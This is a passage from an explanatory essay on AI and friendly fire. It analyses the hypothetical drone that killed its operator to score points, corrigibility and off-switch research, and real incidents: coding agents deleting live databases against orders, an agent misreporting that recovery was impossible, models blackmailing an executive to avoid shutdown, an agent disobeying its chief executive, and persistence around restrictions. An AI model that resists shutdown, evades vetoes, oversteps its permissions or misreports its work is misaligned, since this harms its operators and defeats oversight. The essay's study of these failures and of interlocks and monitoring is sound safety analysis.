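A firing zone protects friendly troops only if they stay outside it and the weapon stays inside. Planners can allow for errors by leaving a gap between the zone and the nearest known friends. The gap should be at least

navigation error + lock-on distance + (friends' speed × age of their last reported position at the moment of attack).

The lock-on distance matters because a drone at the edge of its zone may pursue a target outside it. According to CSIS, Ukrainian drones in combat recognise targets at an average range of about 1 kilometre. The table also includes an assumed navigation error of 300 metres and allows for friendly forces moving straight towards the zone.

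| Age of the last position | Friends on foot (5 km/h) | Friends in vehicles (30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.7 km | 3.8 km |
| 10 minutes | 2.1 km | 6.3 km |
| 30 minutes | 3.8 km | 16.3 km |

When reported positions are half an hour old, the gap needed for troops on foot is about as long as the whole flight in the Ukrainian test. Enemy soldiers in the gap would be safe from the drones, so commanders would be tempted to shrink it. Software could reduce the gap by rejecting any target outside the zone, even if the drone is inside. But the gap for vehicles would still depend mainly on how recently they had reported their positions, and troops who are lost may report the wrong position, as the American scouts did in the Gulf in 1991.

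Jamming makes the navigation error much larger. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in an interview summarised in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that electronic warfare had made satellite navigation impossible over Ukrainian territory and would eventually do the same over Russia. A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its speed and a clock, but wind makes the estimate wrong. Suppose a drone flies at 24 kilometres an hour in still air and is set to start searching for targets after ten minutes, when it should have covered 4 kilometres. Against a headwind of 12 kilometres an hour, it will have covered only 2. If its own front line is 2.5 kilometres from the launch site, it will start searching while it is still above friendly troops. Cameras that match the ground below to a stored map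 could catch the error, though they work poorly in fog or over featureless fields.

A weapon that reaches the right place can still hit the wrong people there. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A tighter zone around the petrol station would not have prevented this, and the same could happen to friendly soldiers near a legitimate target.

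Under the American directive, a weapon facing such uncertainty should stop or ask the operator. Jamming can cut off contact with the operator, so that the weapon can only stop. But if a weapon shuts down whenever it loses its position, the enemy can easily disarm it, and armies want autonomous drones largely because they keep working when jammed. Shutting down is still usually the better choice for a cheap attack drone, since the army loses one drone and can send another. A ship under missile attack can't let its guns shut down, so they need limits that jamming doesn't affect, such as fixed stops and bearings to nearby ships that the crew can confirm by eye.

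## The imagined drone that attacked its own operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that killed its own operator. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator had the final say on each strike. The drone scored points for every site it destroyed, so it attacked the operator to stop the vetoes that kept it from scoring. When its trainers began taking points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

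None of this happened. Hamilton later said he had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force said it had run no such simulation. But the story clearly illustrates a system harming friends it has identified correctly, whereas the F-16 pilot who fired on an American radar in 2003 mistook it for the enemy's.

### How a thought experiment became news

The Royal Aeronautical Society held the conference on 23 and 24 May. Its own account, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), gave Hamilton's talk a few paragraphs. It introduced the drone with the words "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation", so readers had no reason to think the test was hypothetical.

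Extracts then spread on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Vice News ran a story headlined "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue", which drew tens of thousands of social media reactions within hours. Channel 4 found similar headlines at Insider and Fox News.

About a day later, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context. On 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the scenario came from outside the military. He still defended its point, saying "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" because the outcome was plausible.

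Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, described an Instagram video that presented the story as fact on the day the society published its note. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical, Air Force says* (2023) found that people were still sharing the story after the clarification.

The official explanations are not entirely satisfying, because Hamilton's quoted words describe training a system in simulation and it is hard to see what context would have changed their meaning. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* notes that the Air Force's headquarters might not have known about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton was the only source for the claim, and he withdrew it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force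 has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident had occurred and could not establish who had devised the thought experiment. The story can therefore illustrate an incentive but is not evidence of how any machine has behaved.

### Why removing the operator would pay

Suppose a drone finds 20 missile sites worth 10 points each, and its operator vetoes strikes on 8 of them. If the drone obeys, it destroys the other 12 and earns 120 points. If it cuts the link to its operator before any veto arrives and destroys all 20, it earns 200.

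The 80-point difference is the drone's incentive to get rid of the veto. It grows with the number of vetoes, so the incentive is stronger under a careful operator who stops many bad strikes than under one who approves nearly everything. Some of the vetoed sites might be friendly air-defence batteries, and the drone would earn points for destroying those too.

The trainers in Hamilton's story responded with a penalty. The table shows the effect of deducting 500 points for killing the operator, and then of also deducting 500 for destroying the tower.

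| What the drone does | No penalty | Penalty for killing the operator | Penalties for both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Kills the operator | 200 | −300 | −300 |
| Destroys the tower | 200 | 200 | −300 |
| Flies behind a hill that blocks the radio | 200 | 200 | 200 |

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that, in general, a penalty protects only what its definition covers. If a system gains by deceiving its programmers and they add a penalty for deception, the system has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

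The 200 points also depend on what the drone does when it receives no signal, which Hamilton's account leaves unclear. In automatic mode, a dead link lets it attack all 20 sites, but in semi-automatic mode it can get no approvals and so no points, and destroying the tower would lose it 120 points. The War Zone asks how the drone could have attacked the operator if every lethal strike needed a person's approval. Perhaps approval affected only the score, and the drone could fire without it.

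In semi-automatic mode, the drone could still earn 200 points by tricking the operator into approving everything, for example by sending misleading pictures. Armies also have a reason to avoid this mode, because enemy jamming would disarm the drone.

As a compromise, the operator could approve targets before launch, and the drone would attack only those if the link failed. Losing contact would then no longer give the drone permission to do more than it could with a working link. If the operator approves the same 12 sites in advance, cutting the link earns 120 points, the same as obeying. The drone would still have a small incentive to cut the link if the operator might withdraw an approval during the flight, and it couldn't attack anything new while jammed.

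### Whether a real weapon could learn this

Many experts doubted the story from the start, and one good reason is that armies do not generally train weapons this way. The Patriot software of 2003 applied fixed criteria. In a weapon with a trained classifier, the learned part may only recognise targets, while a person or ordinary software decides whether to fire. If developers score a classifier on labelling pictures, destroying a tower would not raise its score. The War Zone also asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks with a geofence or fit a separate kill switch.

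This is a strong objection to the story as a description of today's weapons, but a weaker one to the story as a warning. Hamilton was already working on robot F-16s that could dogfight, and a system that chooses its own manoeuvres has many more ways to avoid a veto than one that only labels pictures. A similar incentive can arise even without a points system, in any system that plans its own actions to complete a task and would do worse at that task if stopped, including the office and coding agents in the next section.

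A geofence around the operator and the tower would be an interlock. It would prevent both attacks in the story even if the drone still stood to gain from them, but it would not stop the drone from flying behind the hill. Soares and colleagues object more generally to building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than its designers might find a way around the barrier. A geofence is cheap, and a drone with narrow flight software is unlikely to get around it, but the worry is much more serious for a system that can write code or persuade people.

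Another objection is that the drone would need to understand its operator. To plan the attack, it would have to represent that vetoes come from a person, travel through a tower and would stop if the tower fell. Soares and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it is easy to make a simple system shut down at the press of a button, and that the problem begins only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who press it.

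But trial and error can produce the same behaviour in software that has no concept of an operator, if the simulator allows it. Suppose the simulated world includes the tower, and stray shots destroy it in one training run out of 1,000. In a million runs, the tower would be destroyed 1,000 times, and the drone could score up to 200 points in each of those runs. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so shots at the tower could become more common. Flying behind hills would be even easier to discover by accident, and a reviewer might mistake it for sensible low flying.

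Developers can test for this by training one drone with vetoes and another without them, then comparing how often each loses its link. If the drone with vetoes loses its link much more often, it has probably learned to avoid vetoes.

### Compensating the drone for vetoes

The basic scenario is older than Hamilton's talk. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign that it has turned against people. A capable system could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes adjusting the system's utility function, which gives a number to each possible outcome, so that the system has nothing to gain or lose from the explosion.

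He does this with a correction. If u is the original utility of an outcome in which the explosion happens, the new utility is

v = u − (expected utility with the explosion) + (expected utility without it).

The average is then the same whether or not the explosion happens. The equivalent for the drone is to give it c points for every veto, so obeying earns 120 + 8c points. At c = 10 this is 200, the same as cutting the link.

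If the number of points per veto is set wrong, the drone has an incentive either to cut the link or to provoke vetoes. At 5 points per veto, obeying earns 160 points, which is less than cutting the link would earn. At 15, obeying earns 240, but getting the operator to veto all 20 targets would earn 300. An easy way to provoke vetoes is to aim at things no operator would approve, such as friendly troops. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results for a shutdown button, and warn that a system compensated too much for being shut down might deliberately cause harm so that people press the button.

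The number of points awarded for each veto does not have to be exact if interference loses the drone points. Suppose destroying the tower takes as long as attacking two sites, so the drone scores only 180 points if it cuts the link. Obeying then scores higher as long as the drone gets more than 7.5 points per veto. But this margin for error shrinks as the drone gets better at destroying towers.

Even exact compensation gives the drone no reason to keep its link working. It would leave a faulty radio broken if repairing it lowered its score by one point. If it launched smaller drones, it would not give up a point to fit them with receivers for vetoes. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility more strictly. Under their definition, a corrigible system tolerates correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new systems it builds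 are also corrigible.

They also found that a system with this kind of compensation can raise its expected score by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that its compensation for a shutdown equals the score it would expect if nobody pressed the button. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. Now suppose it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, when the score is 10, so the compensation after tails rises to 10. The system's expected score doubles, although the coin is no more likely to land heads. A drone on a failing mission could similarly raise its expected score by provoking its operator into shutting it down.

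Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the problem was "wide-open". *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that the danger of systems provoking their own shutdown is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought, and proposes making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. The proposal is harder to accept for an armed drone, since threatening friendly troops is a quick way to get someone to shut it down. Letting the drone shut itself down would remove that motive, but it would then do so at once and fly no missions.

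### Learning as though vetoes will not recur

A learning system can become biased against human intervention even when nobody threatens to destroy it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

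Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choices, and to make it learn as though no interruption will happen again. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how valuable an action is by adding the immediate reward r to the value Q of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best next action).
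- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the next action the system actually takes).

When a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate and Q-learning does not. Suppose the drone is approaching a missile site where attacking is worth 10 points and flying past is worth 0, and the operator vetoes 40 percent of attacks. Without discounting, Q-learning values the approach at 10 with or without the tower, so destroying the tower gains nothing. Sarsa values it at 6 with the tower and 10 without. Over 20 sites, that 4-point difference adds up to the same 80 points as before.

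Orseau and Armstrong show how to fix Sarsa with a small change, making it update its estimates with the action it would have chosen itself. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. This result is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must resist interruption.

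The results have limits that matter for weapons. They describe long-run behavior, and for Q-learning and Sarsa they require the system to try every action in every situation repeatedly, which a drone can do only in simulation. They also assume that the designers chose the right reward function, but in Hamilton's story the reward function was the problem. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for AI safety problems, reports that policy-gradient methods, which developers now use widely, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. It also warns that its simple measure of safe interruptibility can fail if a system has advance information about whether an interruption is coming, and a drone near a friendly base might often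 be able to predict a veto.

A system that learns as though vetoes will not recur also learns nothing from them. If the operator vetoes a strike because the site belongs to an ally, the drone will propose the same site on its next flight.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and treats the human's decision as information. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

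Suppose that a strike is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because the target is an enemy missile site, and −30 with probability 0.4, because it is a friendly one. The robot's three options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.
- Dropping the strike is worth 0.
- Waiting for a reliable human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

Waiting is best because the human allows the good strike and stops the bad one. The robot has no reason to disable the veto, because the veto prevents strikes it would regard as mistakes if it knew more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes, as long as it thinks the strike could be either good or bad and the human always chooses correctly.

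The argument holds only if the veto depends on the facts. If the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well by choosing for itself. The same is true if an operator vetoes strikes without looking at them.

The robot also needs to be uncertain. The next table keeps the same payoffs but varies the robot's confidence that the target is an enemy. It also shows how often the human can decide wrongly before the robot does better without the human, if mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

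| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a reliable human | Error rate at which waiting stops being best | Best choice above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −6 | +6 | 33% | Drop the strike |
| 90% | +6 | +9 | 25% | Act without the human |
| 99% | +9.6 | +9.9 | 3% | Act without the human |

If the robot is 60 percent confident in its planned action and the human is unreliable, it does nothing, which is fairly safe. At 99 percent confidence, it may not accept a veto even from a very good operator. If it were completely certain, it would accept a veto only from a human who never made a mistake.

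### When the human is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard every refusal to defer as a failure. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

They also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If U is the value of the action, the human allows it with probability

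1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops the +10 strike 27 percent of the time but allows the −30 strike only 5 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about +3.8 to the robot with 60 percent confidence, so it still defers. The robot with 99 percent confidence expects 7.2 from waiting and 9.6 from acting, and does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

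Real operators may err in ways that don't fit this formula. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made a fatal mistake despite the very high stakes, because they had little time and only the computer's label to go on. A robot that judged the crew unreliable would have been right, but it would have killed the same two airmen by acting on its own label.

A machine can also be overconfident. The experimental US Air Force program reported 90 percent confidence on unfamiliar images but was right only about 25 percent of the time. Suppose a drone had the same fault and its operator made the wrong decision 30 percent of the time. The drone would calculate an average result of +6 from acting alone and +5.4 from waiting for the operator, so it would act. The true average would be −20, compared with −5 if it had waited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an overconfident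 system will be hard to correct.

The machine's confidence should match how often it is right. Designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a machine that has no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the machine has more options. For a weapon, getting the confidence right means testing it on the allied vehicles, odd angles and bad weather it will meet in use.

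The machine and the human may also have different information, a case that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds to the model. Suppose the operator can see only that the strike has a 60 percent chance of being good, and vetoes it. If the drone's sensor shows that the target is certainly an enemy, waiting scores 0 and acting scores 10, so the drone gains by ignoring an operator who has made no error of reasoning. A drone with a faulty sensor would make the same calculation. Sending the sensor data to the operator would help if the operator had time to look at it and a way to check it.

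In the original game, the machine can learn what people want only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper problem, using the example of a system that is uncertain how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and experiments with drugs to find out. It would treat complaints as evidence about which drug works best, but would still resist being switched off. Uncertainty helps only if the machine's method of resolving it is sound, and the designers may have got that method wrong.

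Designers can partly avoid this problem by not leaving the weapon to decide whether to obey its operator. They can require it to wait for the operator's decision whatever it calculates, and enforce that rule with an interlock. They can also authenticate orders, so that a drone rejects a forged command by checking its code rather than by judging the decision. The game still shows when the rule would conflict with the drone's own calculations, and by how much. Better training and information for operators would reduce that conflict. In the case with 90 percent confidence, cutting the operator's error rate from 30 to 20 percent is enough to make waiting the drone's best choice.

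## AI agents that damaged the organisations they worked for

Companies have given control of databases, email accounts and web browsers to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and send messages as well as write text. Some of these agents have harmed the organisations they worked for, although no weapon is known to have attacked its operator to escape a veto. Two accidents with coding agents are documented in enough detail to examine as a friendly-fire investigation would, by asking what information the agent had, which barrier was missing and who could have stopped it.

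### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day of the project, he discovered that it had deleted his live database while that instruction was in force. By the agent's count, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

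The agent broke an order while apparently trying to fix a fault. The order was in its conversation with Lemkin, and when Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". Nothing suggests that it mistook the data for someone else's, so this was not a mistaken identification. The agent was not attacking an obstacle either, because deleting the data did not lift the freeze and gave it nothing obvious to gain.

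Lemkin had ordered the freeze only in chat. The database had no lock comparable to the Patriots' standby setting, so Replit's agent could still change live data throughout the freeze. Lemkin was the only person who could have stopped the deletion, and the agent did not ask him.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the damage. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide for new users described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Lemkin found that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

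### Nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted them. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

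Unlike the Replit case, this was a mistaken identification. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that the agent guessed at the scope of the command without checking it. For a coding agent, telling a live database from a test copy it may destroy is the equivalent of telling friend from foe.

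Several barriers were missing as well. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, but Railway's system let anyone holding the token delete storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so one command removed both.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the agent had | An order to change nothing without permission | A task in a test environment, and a guess about what the command would delete |
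| Missing barrier | A lock on the live database | A token with narrow powers, a confirmation step, separate backups |
| Who could have stopped it | Lemkin, if the agent had asked | Someone at PocketOS, if Railway had required approval |
| How the data came back | Replit's rollback feature | Railway's own disaster backups, according to its chief executive |

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames Cursor and Railway for marketing safety faster than they delivered it. He had a reason to stress his suppliers' faults, and his own company had let the agent work with access to live systems. The criticisms of the suppliers and of PocketOS can both be right, as can those of the cruiser Gettysburg's captain and its faulty software. Either a token with narrower permissions or an agent that checked the volume first would have prevented the deletion.

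Neither accident seems to have had an independent investigation, and most of what is known comes from the customers' posts. Both men published the agents' explanations, and Crane's subtitle says that the agent "confessed in writing". These explanations are weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible account that may have little to do with what caused it. Replit's agent was wrong even about the rollback, which was easy to check. The record of commands is much better evidence, and it gives investigators of coding agents an advantage over those who studied the Black Hawk shootdown without a cockpit recording.

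### The simulated company

In both accidents, the harm did not help the agent complete its task. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested whether 16 models from several developers would deliberately harm their employer, a fictional company.

In the main scenario, the model manages the company's email and has the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. It reads that the company's goals are changing and that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it. It also learns from other messages that the executive is having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown.

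| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models resorted to blackmail far less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the set-up, and in an adapted version o3 blackmailed in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

The models correctly identified the executive and often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. They threatened him because he stood in the way, much as Hamilton's imagined drone attacked its operator. The researchers also tested the threat of replacement separately from the conflict between the model's goals and the company's. Either one alone was enough to make many models behave harmfully, and the models almost never did harm when both were absent.

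In a second scenario, the models could leak confidential plans to a competitor whose aims matched their own, and all 16 did so in at least some runs. In a third, the executive was in mortal danger in a server room, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in some runs. Anthropic itself called that set-up extremely contrived.

The researchers added plain instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage. Blackmail became less common but did not stop, falling from 96 to 37 percent in one test. Lemkin's freeze had the same weakness because it was also an instruction that the model could break.

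### How much a contrived test can show

Critics usually object that the researchers' scenario strongly steered the model towards blackmail. The inbox was short, the emails about the affair and the shutdown were close together, and the model had few other ways to avoid being shut down. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may also continue such a scenario the way a story would. Anthropic conceded most of this, and in 2025 it knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

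The study offers some evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not just playing along with a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it thought it was a test. If it had merely been acting out an obvious game, it should have resorted to blackmail more often in the runs it called a test. But the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what determines its behaviour.

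The objection is much stronger against using the percentages as forecasts. The chance of blackmail in real use is the chance that an agent ends up in such a situation, multiplied by the chance that it then resorts to blackmail. The experiment measured only the second. If one deployment in a million (an invented figure) combined a planned shutdown with a usable secret, a 96 percent blackmail rate would mean fewer than one case per million deployments. The study does show that leading models of 2025 could choose to harm a person they had correctly identified as part of their own organisation, without anyone telling them to.

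### What later models do

The 2025 percentages are out of date. Anthropic changed its training, and its researchers report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has completed the original test without blackmailing anyone. They found that showing a model examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Training worked better when it also taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it fuller descriptions of the character it should have. Fictional stories about admirable AI systems also helped, although they looked nothing like the test.

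That last result is encouraging because it suggests that the models did not simply memorise the right answer to a famous test. But a test can still miss rare failures. A model that blackmails in 3 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without doing so (0.97^100). In a 2026 follow-up that used simulated deployments, Anthropic also found cases in which models pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, and some in which they left misleading records of their work.

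Agents can also disobey out of something closer to conscience. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas in a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model, raised them with colleagues, emailed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and eventually disobeyed him. The researchers had designed the scenario so that the employer seemed to be hiding a serious risk, and some readers will sympathise with Atlas. But an agent that misunderstood the evidence would also conclude that disobeying was justified, and its employer could not easily tell the two cases apart.

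### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the message in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

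Haiku 4.5 was also the first Claude model with no failures on the blackmail test, so a good result on that test did not rule out this kind of mistake. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone to achieve a goal. If so, it treated a real form as practice material, much as the PocketOS agent mistook a live system for a test one, though this time most of the harm fell on outsiders.

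The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, however, that they did not rule out submitting forms. The 1994 radio orders had the same fault, since they left out the Black Hawks. Like the penalties in Hamilton's story, a list of forbidden actions protects only against what its writers thought of. A list of permitted actions, such as only reading pages, would have ruled out submitting the tip form even if nobody had thought of it.

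The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine or ten days later, on 7 or 8 October, so telling them on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only about an eighth. Until then, nobody at the company knew that its system was doing something it should not, so nobody could have decided to stop it.

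Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others involving websites of American government agencies. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

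Most of the cases were forms of what the company calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction when it should stop. These are the closest real examples of an AI system treating a control as an obstacle. They are much milder than blackmail, since the models attacked nobody and, as far as is known, did not try to prevent their own shutdown. But the models were doing ordinary tests and office work, and the researchers had not written a story to provoke them.

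Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is an interlock, and like the order that stopped the Patriots from firing in 2003, it removes a useful capability, since some skills are hard to test without the live web. The company said its new tools blocked all the cases it had described. This check is necessary but weak, because the developers knew those cases when they built the tools. A better test would use cases they had never seen.

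### Limiting what an agent can damage

Narrow permissions would have prevented both database deletions. During Lemkin's freeze, Replit could have withdrawn the agent's permission to change the live database, and its attempt would have ended in an error message. At PocketOS, a token that could manage only web addresses would also have blocked the deletion. Both measures work even if the agent misunderstands the situation or is dishonest.

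Permissions tend to widen over time, though. People get annoyed when an agent keeps stopping for lack of access, and the quickest fix is to give it a broader token and leave that token in place. Practical drift is likely here. Regularly listing what each agent can delete, and removing permissions it has not needed, would catch some of it.

Another approach is to make a person approve each action, but an agent may take hundreds a day. Suppose it takes 500 in an eight-hour day, and two of them delete something. A person approving all of them would have to make a decision about once a minute, and after a week of harmless requests would probably approve the harmful one too. If only deletions need approval, the person makes two decisions a day and has time to look at each. The system has to detect deletions itself rather than rely on the agent to request approval, because an agent that has misjudged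 a command will also misjudge whether to ask.

Making actions reversible helps when every other check has failed. If Railway had hidden the deleted volume for a week before erasing it, the nine-second mistake would have caused only a short interruption. Railway's chief executive said after the accident that the company had changed the command to delay deletion. But a delay protects only what stays inside the system. Nobody can recall a message that the police have already read, so outgoing messages need a check before they are sent.

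Software can also monitor the agent as it works. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that looks for attempts to leave a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This order suits machines that act in seconds, because the person can review the action after it has been stopped.

Such monitors have to work at a very large scale. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean almost 100 cases. It also gives rates of destructive behaviour in coding tests of 18 to 25 percent for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident. These rates do not apply to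 normal use, because testers had written part of the model's output in advance, but the comparison suggests that newer models are improving.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the models. It decided which cases to investigate and how to describe them, much as the Army did when it cleared its own officers over Corporal Fielder's death. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the October disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". In September Anthropic had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests. An outside reviewer is most useful with access to the full logs, which may contain cases the company has not noticed.

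### A rule that the model must fail

Microsoft has proposed limiting persistence through rules for how the model itself behaves. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models and opened it to comment for six weeks. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main clauses. A model must fail at its task if completing it would meaningfully violate the code. It must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping point and may not continue past that point without new authorisation. It should also have no more access than it needs.

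The rule addresses the right problem. An agent that stops at a restriction and reports that it could not finish has done no harm, and people can learn from its report that either the task or the restriction needs changing. But the rule helps only if the agent recognises when it is about to break the rule. Replit's agent had a clear order, so a model that reliably followed the rule would probably have left the database alone. The PocketOS agent, however, mistook the volume it was deleting for a test volume, and Haiku 4.5 had no instruction against submitting forms. The Army's later rule for Patriot crews had a similar gap, since it depended on the computer's label.

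Developers would also have to score the model in training in a way that matches the rule. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for reporting honestly that it can't finish within the rules. If it breaks the rules to finish, reviewers catch it with probability d and deduct P points. Breaking the rules then earns (1 − d) − d × P on average, which is worse than honest failure only if

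P > (1 − d) ÷ d.

The penalty has to exceed 1 point if reviewers catch half of the violations, and 9 points if they catch a tenth. A written code does little if the scoring rewards unnoticed violations, so the rule depends on the same monitoring that took 72 days to find the false tip.

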